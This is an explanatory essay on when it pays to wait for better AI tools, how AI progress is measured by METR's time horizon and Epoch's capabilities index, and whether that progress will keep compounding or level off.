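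An error in the growth rate can also shift the best departure date by centuries. In the blog post *Q* (2020), Appell calculated the best time to leave for Proxima Centauri, a trip of 53,000 years at today's speeds. He assumed that speeds double every 100 years and found that the crew should wait 852 years and then travel for 144. But he says he derived the doubling time from speeds of 27 metres a second in 1800 and 24,000 in 2010, which imply a doubling about every 21 years. With that figure, the wait is about 230 years and the trip about 31, so the crew would arrive more than 700 years earlier than Appell calculated.

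### From ships to projects

When the rule is applied to AI, the voyage becomes a project and the ship becomes the AI tools that speed it up. If the speed of a project doubled every four months, one of the doubling times that researchers report for AI's time horizon, only projects that would take more than about 5.8 months with today's tools would gain from waiting. A 12-month project would finish earliest if it started in a little over four months, two months sooner than if it started today. With a doubling time of seven months, the threshold rises to about 10 months, and waiting would save the same project less than a week.

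When a model's time horizon doubles from one hour to two, the model can complete longer tasks at the same success rate. That doesn't mean the model, or the person using it, finishes one-hour tasks in half the time.

The horizon also gives an estimate of when a model could do a whole project alone. A year of one person's work is about 1,900 hours. The 17-hour horizon that Ethan Mollick reported in 2026 would have to double almost seven times to reach that length, which would take 27 months at four months per doubling. A person who started the work today would finish more than a year before that, and even then the model would fail half the time. On these assumptions, only a project that would take a person nearly three years or more is worth leaving entirely to a model. The estimate is rough, because most projects consist of shorter tasks, and a model can take over some of them long before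 it can manage the whole. That is a reason to start now and use AI where it helps.

### The longest training run

Training an AI model fits the comparison better, because a newer chip performs more calculations for the same money. In *The longest training run*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) asked how long a company should spend on one run. The company has a fixed budget and a deadline. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, but waiting lets the company buy better ones.

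Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys grows at rate g. If the company delays the start slightly, each dollar buys more computing power, in proportion to g, but the chips have less time to run. The gain and the loss balance when the run lasts 1/g, which is also the duration of the best trip to a star. Kennedy fixed the distance and looked for the earliest arrival, while Sevilla and colleagues fixed the finishing date and looked for the most computing.

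In their figures, chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, which made the longest sensible training run about 3.6 years. Better algorithms shortened it to 1.2 years, because a company that waits can also start with a better training method. Growing budgets shortened it further, to six and a half months.

These estimates depend as heavily on growth rates as the starship dates do. In a later update, Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance each year. This gave a limit on training time of about nine months (range six to 14). The training time of the largest language models had grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, so Epoch expected companies to reach the limit around 2027. After that, they would have to add chips faster to sustain the growth in computing.

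Another post, *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, tested the calculation empirically. A defender of the calculation answered that in practice developers mostly weigh how much a model is still improving against the attention and customers they lose by releasing it late. He still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and algorithms kept improving quickly. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on training time, and competition for customers may lead companies to stop well before it.

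### Projects that "could have waited"

In January 2024, Mollick applied the calculation to his own work in *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*, published in One Useful Thing. He and the game designer Justin Gary had made a board game that led teams through the innovation process, and an hour of play often produced a dozen or more good ideas. They were discussing how to improve it when OpenAI released GPT-4. Mollick instead set up a customised ChatGPT that wrote a document with a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes.

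His other, larger example was Wharton Interactive, which he had helped to build for nearly a decade. A team there made games and simulations for teaching business skills, and then toolkits to make such games easier to build. By 2024 he could get much of the same effect with a written prompt. He concluded of both projects that "we could have waited".

By Kennedy's standard, though, work on the first board game began at the right time. The game was working before GPT-4 existed, so waiting for GPT-4 would have delayed it. Waiting would have saved labour, which Kennedy's formula doesn't count, but students would have gone without the Wharton games in the meantime. The improved board game is a better example for Mollick, since he and Gary had not yet built it and would have spent months on something that a prompt could largely replace.

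Mollick suggested that anyone planning a long project should ask how long it will realistically take, how much better AI could become by then, and whether waiting would save more time than it takes. They should also ask whether AI might do the whole project before they finish, or change its purpose. A starship could face this last problem too. A reader of Centauri Dreams remarked that during a probe's 20-year flight to Proxima Centauri, astronomers might build a telescope that takes better pictures of the star's planet than the probe can.

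He warned that people who wait lose the chance to learn, that they may keep putting things off and never start, and that AI may improve less than they expect. He advised readers not to take wait calculations too seriously, and said he wouldn't let one stop him from doing anything he wanted to do.

In the essay, Mollick reported that Sam Altman had apparently told entrepreneurs not to build around GPT-4's limitations, because GPT-5 would fix most of them. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about 19 months later. An entrepreneur who put off a one-year project until then would have waited longer than the project itself would take.

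A blogger later reduced the calculation to asking, before almost any project that will take more than a couple of months, whether AI will finish it first. The question is useful, but two months is a very low threshold. By Kennedy's formula, it would be right only if working speed doubled about every six weeks.

### Changing engines in flight

The comparison is weakest once the journey has begun. Kennedy (2013) notes that after voyagers leave, their technology stays as it was and their resources steadily shrink. A reader of Mollick's essay pointed out that AI projects differ because a team can switch to a better model when one is released and keep its data, tests and understanding of the problem. The reader suggested being ready to adopt new models instead of waiting for them.

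A project that can adopt every improvement as it comes speeds up throughout. By the same mathematics, work that would take T₀ with today's tools then takes ln(1 + r·T₀)/r. The table compares the three options when working speed doubles every four months.

| Length with today's tools | Start now, never upgrade | Wait for the best date, never upgrade | Start now, keep upgrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 4.1 months |
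| 12 months | 12 months | 10 months | 6.5 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |

If upgrading takes no time or effort, starting now is always better than waiting. The upgraded project is never slower than one that started later, and it has a head start. Real upgrades do take time and effort, since people have to learn a new tool and check that old work still holds. A team that had to rebuild everything for each new model would be in a position much closer to that of a starship's crew.

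Even training runs allow some upgrading. A commenter on a copy of *The longest training run* observes that developers regularly save a partly trained model and can resume training it later, with an improved method if they have one. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a company buys new chips during a run but keeps its original training method. In that case, the longest sensible run was about ten months, compared with six and a half months if the company could change neither the chips nor the method.

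Another comment there gives the example of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA. A rival started later with a faster technique, the public project also switched techniques, and the two finished a first draft at about the same time. This account simplifies the history, because the public project kept its own version of the technique. Unlike the public project, a crew already in space could not have responded to its rival.

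### What the early work is for

People also learn by starting early. A reader of Centauri Dreams recalled a computation that ran for a year in 1982 on a $100,000 machine. About two decades later, his three-year-old home computer could have finished it in under two hours. He saw this as encouragement to wait, but added that he would have learned nothing in 1982 if he hadn't written and tested the program.

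He had no reason to wait even if he ignored the learning. Going from a year to two hours over two decades takes about 12 doublings in speed, or one every 20 months or so. At that pace, only computations of more than about two and a half years were worth postponing. Waiting even one year would not have gotten him the answer any sooner, though the improvement since then makes delay look wise in hindsight.

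The first weeks of an AI project often show whether it is worth finishing. If a researcher finds out in a month that the question is badly posed, that month was not wasted, even if a faster model comes out next year. Mollick likewise thought the time he spent on his games was not wasted, because they taught him how to get an AI to build one. He added that people who start a project to learn should work more experimentally than those who only want the finished product.

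Kennedy's formula also accounts only for the date of arrival. A firm that needs new accounting software before the tax year ends can't use a better version that arrives afterwards. Other work is worth doing for its own sake. Mollick gives the example of chess, which people still play although computers easily beat them, and someone who wants to write a novel may feel the same way.

### If the engines stop improving

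A crew that waits on Earth for better engines needs somebody else to keep building them. The reader with the 1982 computation noted that if everyone put off buying a computer until next year's model, sales would collapse and a better model might never arrive. AI companies likewise use revenue from today's models to help pay for the next ones, so waiting can make sense for one customer but can delay or prevent the better models if most customers do it.

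Kennedy expected growth to continue through almost anything. Centauri Dreams' *Growing Our Way to Centauri* (2006) describes his historical case, which includes the Black Death that killed perhaps a third of Europe's people. The population took until 1600 to recover, but Europeans had sailed around the world by 1522. He also thought a single invention was unlikely to change the overall rate much, so a crew should not delay in the hope of a breakthrough. The centuries he surveyed may be a fair guide to a 635-year wait, but they have little bearing on whether AI will keep its pace over the next eight months.

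He did recognise that leaving earlier could be better if the rate of growth changed. The harm from a wrong guess depends on the length of the journey. If ships stopped improving on the day the crew for Barnard's Star decided to wait, the 636 lost years would add only 5% to a 12,000-year voyage. If AI tools stopped improving, a person who had put off a 12-month project for the recommended four months, hoping to finish two months early, would add 35% to the project's length. If improvement will either continue at the same pace or stop at once, waiting is worthwhile only for someone at least two-thirds sure it will continue, and only if the project can't switch to better tools along the way.

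## How fast is AI improving, in everyday terms?

Anyone deciding whether to wait for better AI, or comparing it with a car or a rocket, needs a figure for how fast it is improving. The two most common measures are METR's time horizon, which is expressed in hours of skilled human work, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, which gives each model a score in points. Both show rapid progress, but it looks very different on each.

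### Hours of work

METR introduced its measure in March 2025. According to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), METR timed experts on 170 tasks, from jobs of a few seconds to projects of eight hours, and gave the same tasks to 13 models dating back to 2019. The oldest, GPT-2, failed every task that took a person more than a minute. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed half of the tasks that took a person about 59 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon, or the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, had doubled roughly every seven months.

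Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 89 days for models released since 2024, and in June Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave roughly four months. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, it grows about 17-fold in a year.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4 times | 12 times |
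| Since 2024, as of January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times | 295 times |
| Later readings in 2026 | about 4 months | 8 times | 64 times |

The 89-day figure rests on only two years of models, so a single strong release can change it noticeably.

### Why the readings stop at 16 hours

METR estimates a model's horizon by plotting the model's success rate against task length, fitting a smooth curve, and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. METR has few very long tasks, so if a model passes most of them, the crossing point lies beyond the data and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR therefore calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 17 hours that Ethan Mollick reported is just over that limit.

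Readings below the limit are uncertain too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR's range for the 50% figure extended past 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The curve through the 50% and 80% points is shallow, so a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot. If the model had passed 55% of the tasks at its 50% horizon instead of half, and had improved equally elsewhere on the curve, its 50% horizon would have been about 40% longer.

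METR also revises its figures. It listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours in February 2026, but at about 12 hours after it corrected its method in March. METR could add longer tasks, but someone has to do each one to time it, and a 40-hour task occupies an expert for a working week. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) warned that METR's chart, the most famous in AI, might soon be obsolete.

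### A steady climb or a multiplication

The ECI doesn't depend on timing people. It combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. As the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes, the method places models and benchmarks on one scale, so it can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. In a simple version, a model with capability C succeeds on a benchmark of difficulty D with probability

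1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a depends on the benchmark. The odds of success are e^(a(C − D)), so each extra point of capability multiplies them by the same amount. Suppose ten points triple the odds. A model that succeeds half the time will then succeed 75% of the time after gaining ten points, and 90% after gaining 20.

The best score now rises by about 14 to 16 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024 and puts the rate since then at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch AI page gives 14. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

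These points have no natural zero. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rise from 150 to 165 doesn't mean AI became 10% better, just as 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C.

How fast AI seems to be improving depends on the scale used, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 show. They were released 29 months apart, and ECI scores rose 24 points between them, from about 126 to 150. In METR's January table, the time horizon rose from three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5, making it about 61 times as long. That is nearly six doublings, so each doubling went with a gain of about four ECI points. Someone looking at the ECI scores will naturally think of a car climbing a hill at a steady speed, while someone looking at the time horizons will think of a rocket or an epidemic.

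Even the ECI has not always risen steadily. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. A car at constant speed is therefore a reasonable analogy for the public ECI since 2024, but a poor one for the whole period since GPT-4.

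A yearly growth factor also means little unless the reader knows what is growing. The horizon has recently grown about eightfold a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eight times in early 2026. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer produces per day, but said this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. The horizon measures capability, revenue is closer to a measure of how widely AI is used, and lines of code are a rough measure of work inside one company.

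### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The newest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. After spending 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff said they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

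The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and can't be compared directly with Epoch's scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's plainer wording, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in one year as in the previous two.

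Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that when METR included every developer's models, its estimate fell to 1.4 times the old pace. A year would then bring about as much progress as 17 months did before. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

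Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others a road map for going faster.

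Public scores don't clearly show the acceleration either. In November, Noahpinion still described AI progress as steady and rapid, illustrating it with Epoch's index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that, judging only by released models, one can argue that little changed apart from one jump with Anthropic's Mythos. He thinks that argument fails once the unreleased models are included.

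"Twice as fast" makes most people think of a car going from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour. That is correct for points on an index, but the same phrase can describe a much larger change in the time horizon. If points rise in step with doublings of the horizon, as they roughly did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, twice as many points a year means twice as many doublings. A horizon that had been growing eightfold a year (three doublings) would then grow 64-fold (six doublings), though METR didn't report such a jump.

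Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If AI did 55% of a project 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take about half as long as before.

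Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, 2026). This doesn't directly contradict METR's figure, because METR compared Anthropic with its own past. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic without AI would be working at 1.2 times its old pace, and AI raises that to twice the old pace, a speed-up of about 1.7 times. But METR did find that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration. METR also thought the company's models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

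### If cars had improved like computers

People used an imaginary car to explain the pace of computing long before they did the same for AI. In *The Mighty Micro* (1979), the British psychologist and computer scientist Christopher Evans wrote that if cars had developed as computers had, a Rolls-Royce would cost £1.35 and do three million miles to the gallon. In 2015 Brian Krzanich, then head of the chip maker Intel, said that a 1971 Volkswagen Beetle that had improved at the same pace would by then reach 300,000 miles an hour, do two million miles to the gallon and cost four cents.

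These numbers sound enormous because they cover decades. A real Beetle could reach about 80 miles an hour, so Krzanich's car became 3,750 times as fast in 44 years, which means its speed multiplied by about 1.2 each year. Its fuel economy and price improved by a factor of about 1.3 a year. If a real Rolls-Royce did 12 miles to the gallon, Evans's version became 250,000 times as economical in the 33 years after the first electronic computers, or a factor of about 1.5 a year.

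Measurements of real chips support the saying, which describes what computers had already achieved, but it badly understates how fast AI's time horizon is growing. A one-hour horizon would reach an hour and a half after a year of growth at 1.5 times a year, compared with eight hours at the recent rate. A quantity that grows eightfold a year multiplies by 250,000 in about six years, if it can keep growing for that long.

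A car's range is a better analogy for the time horizon than its speed, because the horizon measures how long a task can be before a model usually fails. METR's horizon grew from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. With the same improvement, a car that could go 500 kilometres on a full tank in 2023 could now go 90,000 kilometres, more than twice around the Earth, but it would break down on half of trips that long. The technology columnist Robert X. Cringely made a similar point about computers in his 1989 version of the saying about cars improving as fast as computers, in which the car explodes once a year and kills everyone inside.

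### A smartphone in three years

The blog post *AI Progress In Cell Phones (Shortpost)* offers a more recent comparison. IBM's Simon, a 1994 phone with some features of a computer, had one processor core running at 16 megahertz. The iPhone 16, released in 2024, has two cores at 4 gigahertz and four at 2.4, so it is about 1,000 times better by this rough measure. The blogger suggests that readers imagine going from the first phone to the second in three years.

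The phones improved by a factor of about 1.26 a year, while a thousandfold gain in three years means a factor of ten a year. The blogger measures AI progress by the computing used in training, which was 3 × 10²³ operations for the first ChatGPT and about 10²⁶ for GPT-5. But that is an increase of about 333 times, not 1,000. It works out to a factor of about seven a year over three years, or about eight over the 33 months that actually separated the two releases. The GPT-5 figure is also an estimate, since OpenAI doesn't publish it.

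The comparison describes past progress and happens to come close to a better measurement. METR put GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, at 36 seconds and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, which is roughly 350 times as long. The two figures come from different versions of METR's test, but they support a multiple in the hundreds. Training compute alone is weaker evidence because it measures what a company puts into a model, not what the model can do.

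The blogger also claims that anyone who last tried AI two months ago is as far behind as someone with a five-year-old smartphone. But by the post's own numbers, three years of AI progress equal 30 years of phone progress, so two months of AI equal only about 20 months of phones. Matching the five-year-old phone would take a six-month gap.

### Five centuries in five years

In February 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, suggested a far more extreme analogy, which Twyman reproduces in *The Approach of the 2030s*. In it, a typical person lives in England from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the five centuries feel like five years. In the first year the state religion keeps changing, but people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. Railways arrive in January of the fourth year, the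 telephone in July and aeroplanes in November. By the end of the fifth year, experts are arguing about whether a chatbot is intelligent.

This comparison is about how fast events move relative to the person living through them. A hundred years of history pass for every year the narrator experiences, but nothing grows by a fixed factor of 100. Although the ratio stays the same throughout, life hardly changes in the first year and becomes almost unrecognisable in the last two.

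Kokotajlo describes a predicted future with vast numbers of superhuman AIs that think at least 100 times faster than people. No measurement shows history moving at that rate now. The closest figure is METR's finding of about two years of earlier progress in one year, which covers only benchmark scores at a single company. That ratio would have to be about 50 times larger to reach 100. Noahpinion quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that today's AIs already work at about ten times human speed, but that doesn't make everything around them happen ten times faster.

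Kokotajlo thinks his comparison may understate the change. The population around his narrator grows from about 400 million to 7 billion, but the number of AIs could grow far more, and the AIs would probably also become faster and much more intelligent. The comparison could also overstate the change, because everyone in England except the narrator lives at full speed, laying railways and learning to drive as well as inventing things. If AIs think quickly but people still do most of the building and adopting, inventions could accumulate much faster than daily life changes.

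### The seven-month figure a year later

A writer who said in 2025 that AI's time horizon doubled every seven months was using METR's own long-run estimate. At that rate, the horizon would have grown from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a little over three hours a year later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. It would have reached about eight hours with a four-month doubling time and about 17 with the 89-day one, so a writer who now switches to the shortest doubling time could overstate the pace instead.

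The error grows when people use the old rate to predict a date. Infobae reported in 2025 that, on METR's trend, models would be able to do month-long tasks (167 working hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. If the length of task they can do keeps doubling every four months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, they would get there around May 2027. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in May 2025 that METR's study was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of human-level AI. That was a reasonable conclusion from a seven-month doubling time, but the later figures weaken it.

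Estimates of Anthropic's acceleration have changed even faster. Zvi notes that the company put it at at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September 2026. The company later estimated about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, and by early November METR had raised the estimate to 1.9, largely because it could include newer, unreleased Anthropic models.

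## Will progress keep compounding or level off?

A doubling time measured on past models applies to future ones only if the trend continues. In debating whether it will, people have compared AI with the early weeks of an epidemic, the world airspeed record and steam power, and each comparison implies a different curve. Early in an epidemic, cases multiply before most people notice. The airspeed record rose through several kinds of engine, then stopped rising. Steam kept its old uses after about 1900, but engineers chose other engines for new problems.

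### The early weeks of an epidemic

In a September 2025 blog post called *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, compared talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when commentators treated a pandemic as a remote possibility although case numbers already pointed to one. He extended METR's trend and predicted that models would work on their own for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, so he was right, at least by METR's standard of succeeding half the time.

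That same month the comparison reached a far larger audience. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) asked readers to think back to February 2020, when anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked odd. Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, thought AI was in the same "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger. His evidence came mostly from his own work, where he would describe an app to an AI model, leave for four hours and come back to a finished program. He expected lawyers, accountants and doctors to have the same experience soon, and said the people building AI expected it within one to five years.

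The comparison fits the shape of the early curve better than its speed. Shumer recalls that the world changed in about three weeks. If cases double every three days, three weeks is seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase. At four months per doubling, AI's time horizon would take 28 months to grow as much. Readers who took the three weeks literally would have expected an upheaval by March 2026.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI anxiety*, accepted that AI is powerful but doubted that the economy could absorb it so quickly. Fewer than one in five US business establishments used AI, and large firms would first have to redesign their work and retrain staff. He also cited the economist Charles Jones, who argues that the slowest part of a connected system limits the whole. Faster coding does little for a project that is waiting for a power station or a permit. Pethokoukis thought some urgency might be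 justified, but probably not analogies to early 2020. Shumer had also written that disruption would take time to spread through the economy, but the two disagree more about how fast AI will spread than about what it can do.

Another critic, Pavón, objected to what the comparison implies about control. *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* argues that Covid was biological and indifferent to human institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation and procurement. This contrast is too sharp, because governments slowed Covid considerably by closing schools and workplaces. If anything, an epidemic is a more hopeful comparison than Shumer suggested when he wrote that he and most of the industry had almost no influence over what was coming.

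Epidemics also level off. At first each infected person infects several others, so cases multiply. Later, many of the people a patient meets have already had the disease, so growth slows even if nobody intervenes. *Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* describes total infections as following an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. AI progress grows in a similar way, because better models help researchers build the next ones and bring in money for more chips. But nobody has established what corresponds to the shrinking pool of people left to infect. It could be training data, electricity, investors' money or good research ideas, and each would run out at a different time.

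### Why the bend is hard to see

The simplest sigmoid is the logistic curve. If the ceiling is K, the initial growth rate is r and the curve reaches half its ceiling at time h, then its height at time t is

K / (1 + e^(−r(t − h))).

Long before h, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t − h)). Dividing the logistic curve by that exponential gives 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − h))), which equals 1 − p, where p is the share of the ceiling reached so far. The logistic curve is therefore below the exponential by exactly a fraction p of the exponential's value. The table applies this to a quantity that at first doubles every four months.

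| Share of ceiling reached | Gap below the exponential | Largest growth still possible | Time until halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 times | 27 months |
| 10% | 10% | 10 times | 13 months |
| 25% | 25% | 4 times | 6 months |
| 50% | 50% | 2 times | none |

If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon were a tenth of the highest AI could ever reach, the ceiling would be 120 hours, or three working weeks, and growth would slow sharply within about a year. Yet today's models would be only 10% below the exponential trend.

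METR can't measure a gap that small in a single model. In its January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729 minutes. If an exponential trend had predicted exactly 320 minutes, a true horizon of 170 minutes, 47% lower, would still fit the interval. A logistic curve could therefore be almost halfway to its ceiling, with room to only slightly more than double, before this one measurement ruled out either curve.

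The interval is wide partly because few tasks determine it. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take a person one to two hours but none of those that take two to four. METR's fitted curve couldn't match both results closely, and it put the horizon at 59 minutes. The post warns against drawing large conclusions about AI's future from just 14 samples.

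A trend fitted to many models is much less uncertain than the estimate for any one of them, because errors that make some estimates too high and others too low partly cancel. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Its author thinks this interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats METR's figures for how long tasks take people as exact. Still, if several models in a row fell well below the trend, researchers could detect a slowdown that they couldn't detect from one model.

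On a logistic curve, the doubling time only gets longer. The growth rate falls by the share of the ceiling already reached, so a doubling time that started at four months is more than five months at a quarter of the ceiling. METR's estimates of the doubling time have instead shortened since 2019, from about seven months to about four, so no single logistic curve describes the whole period well, though a series of them might.

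### Engines and the airspeed record

The airspeed record is a familiar example of such a series. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says the record passed through three or four generations of engine, including propellers and turbojets (Alexander, 2026). Engineers improved each type until it reached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. The last was the ramjet, which reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Alexander says there wasn't the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster.

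Engineers could have built faster planes. The SR-71, an American spy plane, set the current jet speed record in 1976, but nine years earlier the rocket-powered X-15, which a bomber carried into the air, had flown about twice as fast. Few customers needed that speed enough to pay for it. AI progress could also level off while researchers still know how to build better models, if the next one would cost more than anyone expects to earn from it.

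The airspeed record also counts against predictions of an early plateau. An expert on propellers could have correctly predicted the top speed of propeller planes and still underestimated how fast aircraft would eventually fly, because new types of engines kept raising the record for decades.

### Calling the bend too early

Alexander mainly criticizes the slogan that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids. He agrees that it is true, but says it gives no reason to expect growth to level off now. His examples are forecasters who repeatedly predicted that growth was about to level off and were wrong.

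- In countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow down, and it kept going at the same pace. South Korea's may have levelled off last year, but Colombia's and Chile's are still falling.
- Year after year, the projections labelled WEO expected additions of solar power to level off, while actual additions kept growing. Alexander calls their source the World Energy Organization, but WEO stands for *World Energy Outlook*, a report by the International Energy Agency.
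- In early 2026 a team from the Wharton School fitted curves to METR's data and found one that was flattening out. The next model to appear landed far above it.

He picked these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases show that people can predict a slowdown too early, but not how often they do. Anyone who expected spacecraft to keep getting faster after the 1970s made the opposite mistake.

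### What the Wharton team claimed

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* is more cautious than Alexander's summary of it. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They found that the curve's halfway point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. METR had also considered a logistic curve, but put its halfway point far in the future.

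The two groups measured error differently. METR fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a model with a four-minute horizon and one with a two-hour horizon. The Wharton team fitted its logistic curve by minimising squared error in the horizon itself, so the longest horizons, which belong to the newest models, influence the fit most. On that measure, the logistic curve had an average error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. The Wharton team acknowledges that the comparison isn't fair, because the curves were built to minimise different errors and the logistic curve has more parameters.

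They also proposed an explanation that closely resembles the history of the airspeed record. In their second model, an AI system's capability is the product of two parts, the base model and its ability to reason step by step, and each part follows its own sigmoid. The fit puts the halfway point for base models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. Reasoning took over as base models slowed, much as turbojets took over from propellers. In this model, growth levels off unless there is another breakthrough.

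Ge and colleagues say that data alone can't rule out either continued exponential growth or a plateau, and they call exponential growth plausible. They offer their analysis as "a compelling alternative rather than a definitive rebuttal" and say they did not set out to make a rigorous forecast, so Alexander goes too far in describing it as a prediction of the likely path. But readers could easily take the paper as a forecast, because Ge and colleagues also conclude that growth is not exponential, and they gave the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference the blunter title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

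The simple curve's forecast failed almost at once. A logistic curve can at most double after its halfway point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed halfway date, had a horizon of 214 minutes, and six months later Claude Opus 4.6's was more than three times as long. The two-part model is harder to judge because its second bend falls in mid-2026 and METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. Epoch AI's index, which doesn't have that limit, showed no levelling off by September 2026.

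### The same past, different futures

Even a better fit would not settle the shape of the curve. The LessWrong reanalysis fitted four shapes to METR's newer data: steady exponential growth, two curves that accelerate, and one with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, by July 2032 models succeed half the time at tasks that would take a person 125 years. The faster accelerating curve reaches that point in December 2029, and the curve with a ceiling almost never does.

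An accelerating curve is just as hard to extend as one that levels off. In a comment on METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of its authors explained that the paper made no forecast of accelerating progress because it would have been too speculative, with no good way to tell whether progress sped up by 10% or 20% with each doubling. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 20% less, it happens after 20. Nobody expects a literally infinite horizon, but the example shows how far forecasts can diverge under two assumptions that look very similar over the first few doublings.

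A bend in the trend could also come from how progress is measured rather than from the models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's results for 228 tasks to estimate how difficult each task is for AI. Difficulty generally rises with the time a person needs, but hardly at all between about two and 30 minutes. Progress from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

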